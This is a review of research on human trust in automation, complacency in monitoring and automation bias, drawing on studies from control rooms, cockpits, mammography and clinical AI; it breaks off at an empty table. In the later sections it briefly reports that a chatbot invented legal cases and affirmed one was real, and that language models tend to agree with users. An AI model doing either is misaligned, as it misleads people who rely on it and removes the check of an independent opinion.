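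Suppose an experienced operator rates her trust in the controller at 7 and her self-confidence at 5. The difference is +2, so she leaves the controller on. A fault then lowers her trust to 4, the difference becomes −1, and she takes over. A trainee with the same trust of 4 rates his self-confidence at only 2, so his difference is +2 and he leaves the controller on.

People do not switch the moment the comparison changes sign. Gao and Lee later gave the preference for automation some inertia, in a model that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write as

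*P*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*P*(*n* − 1) + *s*[*B*(automation) − *B*(manual)] + random variation.

Here *P*(*n*) is the operator's preference for the controller at decision *n*, which is her trust minus her self-confidence. The two *B* terms are her current beliefs about the controller's capability and her own, and *s* is how fast her preference follows those beliefs. If *s* is 0.3 and her preference starts at +2, but she now believes the controller is one point worse than she is, her preference falls to 1.1, 0.47 and 0.03 over the first three decisions and becomes negative only on the fourth. She therefore relies on the controller for three decisions while believing that it is less capable than she is.

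John Lee found that a time-series model of trust and self-confidence, with a term for each person's general leaning, explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used automatic control. That is a close fit for a psychological model, although the individual leanings account for some of it. Jieun Lee's second experiment, in which ten students gave 90 pairs of ratings, produced a weaker result. Students used the automatic pump 31% of the time when their trust was higher than their self-confidence and 25% of the time when it was lower. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it would have been far larger if the balance between trust and self-confidence strictly determined whether students used the pump.

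Even an operator who follows the rule exactly can choose badly if she misjudges her own ability. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation copied each participant's past behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they had, yet participants had more confidence in themselves. They also describe research on an imperfect car navigation aid. Its errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were more confident that they knew the way.

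### What people base their trust on

Lee and See's 2004 review organised these results into a model that much later research has used. They sorted the information that supports trust into three kinds:

- Performance is what the automation does and has done. The tank has stayed near 60% for two years.
- Process is how it works. The operator knows that the controller reads a single sensor and so cannot detect that the sensor has stuck.
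- Purpose is why its designers built it. They meant it to hold the level steady, and never intended it for the foaming liquid that the plant now wants to store.

An operator who judges the controller only by its past performance will trust it most just before the sensor sticks. If she also understood how the controller works, she would know which failure to look for, and if she knew what it was designed to do, she would know when its past performance was no longer a reliable guide. Lee and See argued that trust is more stable when it rests on several of these grounds than when it rests on one.

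Lee and See also distinguished three routes by which such information becomes trust. On the analytic route, the operator works out the likely outcomes, which takes time and a good understanding of the system. On the analogical route, she places the controller in a category, such as equipment from a reliable maker, or goes by its reputation. In one study they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this. On the affective route, she responds to how the system feels. Lee and See thought this route influenced the other two more than the reverse. They quote a boiler operator who used to judge the fire by its colour and the machine by its sounds. He felt uncomfortable when computerisation took him away from them, partly because he had lost real information.

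Calibration, the match between trust and capability, is one of their measures of appropriate trust. Another is resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who rates her trust at 7 for a controller that works 70% of the time and 7.5 for one that works 99% of the time has poor resolution, and her ratings will barely drop if a controller becomes much less reliable. A third measure, specificity, has two forms. Functional specificity means trusting each part according to what that part can do, and temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the capability changes. An operator might trust the tank controller about right on average over a year but far too much during the two weeks when its sensor was dirty, which a measure of average calibration would miss.

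Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed studies published between 2002 and 2013 and divided trust into three types by what makes it vary. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on conditions such as workload, risk and mood. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system, including both what a person knows beforehand, such as a brand's reputation, and what they learn by using it. These categories may help identify why an operator trusts a controller too much. For example, better displays might correct a mistaken lesson from experience, but they will not reduce the workload of a night shift.

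The machine's own record is the best supported of these influences. A 2011 analysis that pooled studies of trust in robots found an average correlation of about 0.26 between trust and the factors measured. In experiments that changed one of those factors, trust shifted by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. The robot's performance and attributes mattered most. But only ten studies were suitable for the correlational analysis, and a correlation of 0.26 leaves more than 90% of the differences in trust unexplained.

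Lee and See collected estimates of the level of reliability at which trust collapses, and these ranged from 90% down to 60%, depending on the system and the setting. When automation started out unreliable and then improved, people trusted it less than its later performance deserved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined, so a machine that deteriorates after a good start is a likely cause of overtrust.

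### Whether stated trust predicts what people do

Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. In Jieun Lee's experiments, the correlation was 0.31 among the first group of students and 0.09 among the second, too small to distinguish from zero. Habits may have changed between the studies, as Muir and Moray's students used the automatic pump about 12% of the time and Lee's first group about 64%. Several students in Lee's first group used only one mode throughout, so any changes in their trust did not show up in their use.

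Whether people check automation matters more for safety than whether they switch it on. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored a pump less when they trusted it, and John Lee found in his fourth experiment that they monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. But Bagheri and Jamieson found no link between trust ratings and monitoring in 2004, and Bailey and Scerbo found one in 2007 only after pooling two experiments.

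Sample size may partly explain why a link between trust and monitoring appears in pooled data but not in some small experiments. With 16 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, while with 60 it needs to reach only about 0.25, so a small experiment could miss a modest link. Results also depend on whether a study tracks changes within each person or compares different people. If an operator's trust rating falls from 8 to 5 after a fault and she starts checking more, her trust and monitoring are clearly moving together. But if one operator gives a rating of 8 and another gives 5, they may be using the scale differently. Following individuals over many trials, as Lee and Moray did, is therefore the better way to find a link. The evidence is weakest for comparisons between people, which a manager would need in order to predict which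 member of a crew will stop checking.

General attitudes are even worse predictors. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire meant to measure people's potential for complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests. Lee and See speculated that trusting people might be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. An employer who used such a questionnaire to screen out complacent operators might have rejected the people who were better at detecting failures.

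Lee and See cite research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred an automated aid to a human one, yet were more likely to reject its help. Responsibility may partly explain this. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let operators of a pasteurisation plant delegate control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was in fact the same controller. Operators' trust was more closely related to their decision to delegate when they thought they were dealing with a machine. The researchers suggested that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but are solely responsible when the partner is a machine.

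People can also rely on automation they hardly trust. If controlling one tank by hand takes 15 minutes of every hour, an operator can control at most four that way. If she is responsible for ten tanks, at least six will run automatically, even if she distrusts every controller. Her trust may affect which tanks she controls by hand, but the staffing level determines most of her reliance. Workload also limits checking, so operators who have other tasks miss failures they would catch if monitoring were their only job.

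An operator may also rely on automation despite seeing the risk, because she could lose her bonus if a batch is late. In other jobs, people have no alternative to the automation. The Miami controllers whose radar display froze in 1976 had no second picture of the traffic to compare it with. An investigator who infers overtrust from reliance in such a case will recommend training people to be more sceptical, when they may already have been sceptical and needed more staff or another source of information.

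### Tracking trust as it changes

A rating given at the end of a shift cannot show that trust was too high for ten minutes in the middle. Asking more often interrupts the work, and the wording of the question can influence the answer. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that Lee and Moray's instructions told participants they would be assessing "the plant's performance" on criteria that included trust. This may have encouraged participants to base their trust ratings on performance, which would make the equation fit better than it should.

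Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure trust without asking people about it. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes work by Lu and Sarter that infers trust from eye movements, such as how long a person looks at one place, and a model by Xu and Dudek that treats trust as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the machine's performance and the person's behaviour. Others have recorded brain activity, heart rate and sweating. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues caution that such signals depend heavily on the task. An operator's heart rate may rise because she distrusts the controller or because three alarms have just sounded.

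Newer models also use different equations at different times. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) computes the next level of trust from the system's latest performance, several past levels of trust and an outside influence, much as Lee and Moray did. But it switches between sets of coefficients, so that trust can fall quickly after poor performance and rise slowly after good performance, and it fits the coefficients separately for each supervisor. These changes address two known weaknesses of a single average equation, but they require enough data on each supervisor to fit the coefficients.

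A machine that could estimate its supervisor's trust might warn her when that trust was too high. If the estimate is based on her behaviour, however, it is reliable only when trust drives that behaviour. The operator with ten tanks relied on six controllers because of her workload, but such a system would count her reliance as trust. If it then prompted her to check the controllers more often, it would add to that workload.

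## Why people check reliable automation less often

A tank operator who compares the level reading with the flow meters spends a minute she could have spent on another tank, and she almost always finds nothing wrong. It would not be surprising if she checked less often over the months. Researchers have spent more than three decades studying whether operators like her do check less, what causes them to miss failures, and whether checking less is a mistake.

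### The 1993 experiment

An early laboratory test found little sign of complacency. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone had volunteers watch a simulated air traffic control display for two hours, looking for aircraft on conflicting courses. Some had a computer aid that pointed out the conflicts but failed once early in the session and once late. The aided volunteers were slow to respond to the first failure, but by the second they did as well as volunteers who had worked without the aid. If a long period of reliable operation had made them complacent, they should have handled the late failure worse than the early one.

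In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 participants, divided between two experiments, use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, each participant had three tasks at once: keeping a drifting target centred, switching pumps to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watching a set of engine gauges. They did the first two by hand. Automation corrected any gauge that went out of range, and the participant had to step in when it failed to do so.

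Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some participants the automation always caught 14 of them (87.5%), and for others it always caught nine (about 56%). For the rest it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants whose automation's reliability stayed constant detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation's reliability alternated detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automatic control.

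In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught nearly every failure whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see. Participants in the first experiment missed them because they were also flying and pumping fuel.

Detection suffered in this experiment when the automation's reliability stayed the same from one ten-minute period to the next, so the result is not quite that reliable automation makes people complacent, as it is often summarised. The 33% is an average that includes participants whose automation missed nearly half of all malfunctions. If the groups were equal in size, these participants could have detected at most 66%, even if those with the better automation had detected nothing. That is still well below the 82% detected by participants with alternating automation, who repeatedly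 went through bad spells and may have learned that a good spell would end. The others had no such reminder and may have settled early into a habit of how often to look.

The failures were also frequent. Even the better automation missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas a tank controller might run for a year without a fault.

### Not looking, and looking without noticing

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman made the test more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, in either the first or last ten minutes. Participants who also had the tracking and fuel tasks were less likely to catch the failure than those who only watched the gauges, and they were less likely to catch it late in the session than early. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the repeated failures used in the 1993 design.

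A more mundane explanation for the missed failures was that the gauges sat at the edge of the screen, away from the tracking task. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved them to the centre, but participants still missed failures. The same year, Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking display, so that anyone looking at the target was also looking at the gauges, and participants again missed failures. Having the gauges in view was not enough if participants' attention was on the target.

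In other settings people do look less. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded the eye movements of experienced air traffic controllers who had an aid for detecting conflicts. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to notice it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than they did when working manually. Designers who want to prevent such misses need to know whether people are failing to look, because moving a display may help someone who isn't looking at it but wouldn't have helped Duley's participants.

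Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They attributed Thackray and Touchstone's null result to the volunteers having nothing else to do.

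Competition between tasks is probably not the only reason people check less often. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes with no other task. After waits of 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot changed the aircraft's speed, heading, altitude or flaps, and the volunteers had to say whether the change followed a rule. The longer the wait, the more slowly they responded. They also visually explored the display less after long waits and later in the session. The study is small, and a slow response is less serious than a missed failure. But if a wait of a minute and a half has a measurable effect, the near-perfect detection reported in 1993 may be partly due to the gauges needing attention every few minutes.

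Rarity can also cause people to miss events without automation. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling data for AI systems missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, when 10% of the cases were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining the judgements of more people did not lower the miss rate. An operator may likewise look at a faulty reading and pass it as normal because readings nearly always are. Rarity can't explain the 1993 result, since the participants with constantly poor automation met more failures than those with alternating automation. But it is a good reason to be careful with experiments that have no manual comparison group, because people working by hand might have missed the same rare events.

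### The first failure

Someone who has seen a machine fail has a reason to check it that a newcomer lacks. The first-failure effect is the tendency to handle an automated system's first failure worse than later ones. Thackray and Touchstone's volunteers showed this effect, as they were slow only on the first failure. If the effect is general, experiments that average over many failures understate the danger in the workplace, where an operator may meet one serious failure in a career.

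In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), drivers in a simulator made repeated trips with partial automation that worked reliably until it failed at the end of the last trip. Their trust rose over the early trips and then levelled off. When the automation failed, 19 of the 22 drivers intervened only after they had passed the speed limit sign and were already speeding, and two hit the obstacle ahead. Each driver experienced only one failure, so the study did not test whether they would do better the second time.

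The evidence on what happens after a failure is mixed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures of a diagnostic aid affected people's trust and checking more strongly than good experience did, which suggests that one failure could have a lasting effect. Other experiments found that the effect wore off within minutes. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated self-driving car and let them watch YouTube on a tablet. On the third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. Among drivers who met the failures early, attention to the road rose and then fell just as quickly, and by the end of the drive it was not significantly different from the beginning. Trust recovered more slowly, but fully. Drivers' trust ratings fell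 by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference well within chance.

Programmers showed a similar pattern in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. They fixed it in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible failure, and in one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

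Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Across all tasks, participants were no better at catching hidden defects after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). The agent's first attempt was wrong in two tasks out of three, so the study doesn't show how people respond when failures are rare. Participants still missed most hidden defects, and they seem to have been more reassured by a passing check than worried by the agent's record.

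What a person learns from a first failure may matter more than the failure itself. A driver who sees an automated car swerve and then drive well for ten minutes may reasonably conclude that the problem has passed. But an operator who learns that a level sensor sticks whenever the liquid foams knows to check it again when there is foam.

### When checking less is the right decision

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not show complacency. An operator with a dozen instruments can look at only one at a time, so even if she follows the best possible schedule, some failures will happen while she is looking elsewhere. She should fairly be judged against that schedule rather than a perfect record. Moray later described the opposite fault, which he called scepticism, where an operator checks a reliable machine more often than necessary and neglects other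 work.

A simple calculation shows how much difference reliability can make. Suppose each check of the tank controller costs *c*, failures arrive at a rate *r* per hour, an unnoticed failure costs *k* for every hour it lasts, and a check always reveals a failure. If the operator checks every *T* hours, a failure will on average have lasted half that time when she finds it, so

cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *r* × *k* × *T*/2.

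The first term is the cost of checking, which falls as she leaves longer between checks. The second is the cost of unnoticed failures, which rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, and that happens when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rk*)).

Suppose a check costs £2 of her time and an unnoticed failure costs £400 an hour in spoiled product. If the controller fails once in 100 hours, 2*c* and *rk* are both 4, so she should check every hour. If engineers make the controller a hundred times more reliable, so that it fails once in 10,000 hours, *rk* falls to 0.04 and the best interval rises to ten hours.

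| | Fails once in 100 hours | Fails once in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Average time a failure goes unnoticed | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Share of time with an unnoticed failure | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Cost of checks and failures together | £4 an hour | £0.40 an hour |

The operator is checking the new controller as often as she should, and the plant spends a tenth as much time with a hidden fault as it used to. But an investigator sees only the failures. Staff typically found them within half an hour with the old controller and take five hours with the new one, so to the investigator it looks as though standards have slipped badly.

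This defence works only if the operator has good grounds for believing that failures are so rare. If she has watched the controller for 1,000 hours and seen none, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000 hours, because a controller with that failure rate would run for 1,000 hours without a failure about one time in 20. At that rate she should check about every 1.8 hours. The same reasoning would support an interval of ten hours only after some 30,000 hours without a failure, which is more than three years of continuous running. A month without failures is therefore usually too little evidence to justify checking less often, unless the manufacturer or other plants can supply the rest.

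How often to check also depends on how soon a failure causes harm. Suppose a stuck sensor does no damage until the tank overflows five hours later, and the overflow costs £100,000. Checking just under every five hours prevents every overflow, and checking more often gains nothing. This is the best interval whether the controller fails once in 100 hours or once in 10,000. Even at the lower rate, overflows would cost an average of £10 an hour without checks, while the checks cost 40p an hour. When a failure leads to disaster after a known time, greater reliability is a poor reason to check less often, until failures become so rare that the checks cost more than the losses they prevent.

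Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, did this kind of calculation for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. With the costs they assigned, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which supports the charge of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less so. They may instead have been slow to learn how often to look.

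The 1993 result is also hard to explain if people's checking is simply rational. Participants whose automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes had the most to gain from watching the gauges, yet they did much worse than participants whose automation was poor only half the time.

### Measuring what people check

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey answered part of Moray and Inagaki's objection by measuring the checks themselves. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, and the participant had to send the right repair order. As Manzey and colleagues describe the simulation, each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. Verifying most diagnoses takes two to four particular readings. The researchers could therefore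 count how many of the necessary readings a participant opened before accepting a diagnosis. Someone who opened only one of four had checked incompletely, even if the diagnosis was right.

Many participants did not fully check the automated aid's diagnoses. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked more thoroughly than those who had never seen it fail, though some still did not check fully. About a fifth of the participants later acted on a wrong diagnosis, and these were generally people who had not been verifying the aid's advice.

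The benefit of such training may be narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience alarm failures during training and only told the others that failures might occur. Participants who had experienced a missing alarm became better at watching for faults that set off no alarm, but no better at checking the aid's diagnoses. They seem to have learned that this alarm could fail, not that the machine as a whole needed watching. Lee and See recommended this functional specificity, but here it had an unwelcome result.

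Full verification is not necessarily the best standard, although it is a clear one. In the simulation a repair takes 60 seconds, so a wrong repair order wastes about a minute. If a complete check takes 15 seconds, it saves time overall only when the aid is wrong more than one time in four, and the aid was wrong far less often than that. Participants also had other tasks, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. The calculation would be very different if a wrong repair could suffocate the crew, but people in a laboratory know there is no crew. The experiment shows that people accepted diagnoses without the evidence needed to confirm them, but not whether they were wrong to do so, given what was at stake for them.

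### Whether complacency explains anything

In 2004, Dekker and Hollnagel argued that complacency, like trust and workload, is a folk model that no evidence could refute. Writers on the subject defined it with terms such as overconfidence and self-satisfaction, which are no easier to measure. Explanations that rely on it can be circular, as when the tank operator is said to have missed a stuck sensor because she was complacent, and the evidence that she was complacent is that she missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel also complained that people applied the term to situations it was never meant to cover.

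The charge of circularity is fair against the 1993 experiment, which inferred complacency from the failures that people missed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure such concepts separately from performance, which is a good answer for studies that have done so. Metzger and Parasuraman counted controllers' glances, and Bahner, Hüper and Manzey counted the readings people opened before accepting a diagnosis. Either count could have shown that people who missed failures had checked as much as anyone else. The claim that people check some automated systems less than a stated standard requires can therefore be tested, and it has held up in some tests.

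The term "complacency" still only describes what people do, and Dekker and Hollnagel were right that naming the behaviour does not explain it. The explanation has to come from something else, such as competing tasks or what people have learned from working with a machine that rarely requires them to step in. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) shows that learning could explain much of the behaviour. It presents a computer model of a person working with automation, in which experience strengthens or weakens connections between simple units. The model reproduces the basic decline in monitoring, the benefit of varying reliability and the effect of task complexity, although nothing in it corresponds to self-satisfaction. Matching known results is a weak test, but it shows that monitoring could decline in someone whose attitude is not at fault.

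The coding experiment gives some direct evidence about complacency in the old sense of self-satisfaction. Participants rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed a hidden defect. Those who had found and fixed the defect were almost equally confident, so confidence did not distinguish people who had checked properly from those who had not. Dissanayake and colleagues found larger differences in what people did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. They also rated their own checking as more thorough when they had caught the defect, at 4.1 out of five against 3.5.

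## Why people accept wrong advice from machines

Software that controls the level in a tank may also diagnose faults. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 60% while the tank fills, and the software reports that the inflow meter has failed and recommends disconnecting it. If the operator follows this advice, she makes a commission error and loses an instrument she could have used to discover that the sensor was stuck. Psychologists have studied such errors, along with omission errors, since the 1990s, first in cockpits and later in hospitals and offices.

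### Airline pilots and students

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of highly automated airliners in a flight simulator. The automation failed several times without alerting the pilots, and they missed about 55% of these failures. When a warning announced an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed, every pilot shut the engine down. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators of an engine fire. When explaining their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to remember expected signs that had not been there.

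Shutting down an engine on a single warning may be reasonable, since an airliner can fly on one engine and a real fire can destroy the aircraft. The omission rate is also hard to interpret, because nobody measured how often pilots missed the same faults without the automation.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made that comparison with 80 students instead of pilots. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail. The students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button for each of 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

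The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%), although they could have seen that each one was wrong by glancing at a gauge or the map. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Later papers often mix up these figures. The 55% is for pilots' omission errors, and the 41% and 65% are for students. The NASA report also gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but missing 2.44 out of six makes it 59%.

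### Ice and mammograms

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other makes things worse. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that identified the kind of icing, and nine had one that told them what to do. Accurate information helped, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no aid. Wrong information did the most harm when the display gave commands and when the icing was unfamiliar. The pilots could feel the aircraft's behavior but had little time to work out what it meant.

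In mammography, computer-aided detection did much of its harm when it failed to mark a cancer. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a study in which 20 film readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Software marked suspicious areas, but the researchers had chosen the films so that it was wrong about half of the cancers. Readers with the software detected a smaller share of the cancers than a separate group of 19 who saw the same films without it, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark.

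Part of that gap may come from sensible reasoning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a shadow is cancer, and knows that the software marks 80% of cancers and 20% of harmless shadows. If the software leaves this shadow unmarked, the chance of cancer falls to about 6%, and she is right to worry less. But if the software misses half of all cancers, as it did in this test, the chance is still about 14%. A reader who expected the software to work as usual would have given the missing mark too much weight, so the experiment probably overstates the harm that would occur in a clinic where the software works better.

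Alberdi (2009) argued more generally that errors people blame on complacency may often come from complicated decisions under uncertainty. How a person uses the computer's help depends on the case, her skill and the computer's design. A radiologist may ignore a mark on an obviously harmless spot and, minutes later, rely on the absence of a mark to decide a case she found difficult.

### Three routes to a commission error

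People who act on a machine's wrong advice make different mistakes. Some never look at the evidence against it. Some see the contradiction but trust the machine anyway, which psychologists call discounting. Others look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of lawyers who submitted a court brief in 2023 citing six cases that a language model had invented. A search of a legal database would have shown that the cases did not exist. One of the lawyers had instead asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it replied that it was.

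Manzey and colleagues tried to separate the routes to accepting wrong advice, using the simulated space capsule in which participants click to reveal each reading. In their first experiment, 42 engineering students had a diagnostic aid and 14 did not. The researchers warned the students with the aid that it could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

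Seven of those 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened all of them, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had spent longer on each reading than usual. Those who accepted it had spent no longer than when the aid was right.

The second experiment stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of 88 students, 11 accepted it:

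| What the student had done | Number |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not report what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened them all, knew that they contradicted the aid and followed it anyway | 1 |

Three of the four who could not report the readings said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied. It had been much lower. The one student who knew about the contradiction could not give a clear reason for following the aid. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall what they had checked.

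Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who made the error had opened everything they needed. A supervisor auditing the computer logs would have concluded that all 16 had checked carefully.

The recall test cannot rule out that a student noticed the low flow, accepted the diagnosis anyway and later misremembered the flow as normal, much as the airline pilots remembered signs of fire. The viewing times in the first experiment are better evidence that people did not notice the contradiction, because anyone who did would probably have paused. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which most people who made the error had skipped some of the checks, so the proportion who skip checks varies with the task.

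### Effort, authority and responsibility

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why people rely on a machine's output instead of their own judgement. Doing so saves effort, people believe the machine is more likely to be right than they are, or they feel that it shares the responsibility.

There is fairly direct evidence that people skip checks to save effort. Students in the first capsule experiment completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings could confirm a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to operate the system to tell two faults apart. Students whose aid would carry out the repair for them were the most likely to skip these extra operations. Over time, students also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, without losing accuracy. This was a sensible way to save effort, which may be why the habit is hard to break.

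Belief in the machine's authority has weaker support. Skitka's aided students rated their aid as about 82% reliable when it was really 94% reliable, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who thought that the aid made them more accurate did make more errors, with a correlation of 0.59 for commission errors. Those who thought that it failed often made fewer. (The NASA report's text describes this last result the wrong way round, but the signs in its table are clear.)

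Skitka tested authority more directly by asking 70 students to imagine flying a plane with one engine in trouble. The computer and the gauges indicated faults in different engines. Each student made 18 choices, and the stated reliability of each source varied between choices. On average, the students went with whichever source was more reliable and showed no preference for the computer. A similar test about an overheating car, with 69 students, gave the same result. When the conflicting evidence is in front of people, they don't generally discount it in favour of a computer, which fits the single case of discounting among Manzey's 11. But choosing calmly between two printed percentages is very different from responding to a cockpit alarm. The averages also hid the fact that some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

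The evidence for shared responsibility comes mostly from what people said afterwards. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. These are strong correlations for a questionnaire, but students who had relied on the aid may simply have been describing what they did. Mosier and colleagues similarly found that the pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked more and made fewer errors.

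If people relax when they think something else is keeping watch, adding a second person might not help much. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made as many errors. Participants missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If each member of a pair had watched as well as a person working alone, and their misses had been independent, the pairs would have missed only about 10%. They may have left the watching to each other, which is called social loafing. But the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and the same events may have been hard for both to notice, so the result is weak evidence that the students felt they shared responsibility.

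### Doctors with AI advice

Language models add new difficulties. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model's answer may be partly right, that models present invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones, and that they tend to agree with their users. This tendency to agree removes the safeguard of an independent opinion. If a doctor mentions that she suspects pneumonia and the model then suggests pneumonia, she may count its answer as a second opinion when it largely repeats her own.

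Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Because the comparison is with unaided accuracy, the drop shows that the biased predictions made diagnoses worse rather than just failing to help.

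Experience gives people some protection against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade how suspicious mammograms were, using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced were correct 20% of the time and the very experienced 46%. Bad advice still misled the very experienced radiologists in many cases that they could probably have graded correctly by themselves.

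AI training does not remove the problem. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, while those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how the misled doctors would have done alone.

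Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so a doctor using one in late 2026 will encounter fewer errors. That doesn't mean she will catch a larger share of them, and she will have had less practice at catching them.

### Better on average, worse at catching errors

Skitka's students with the aid did better overall than those without it, but much worse when the aid was wrong. The averages in the NASA report show how both can be true.

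| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
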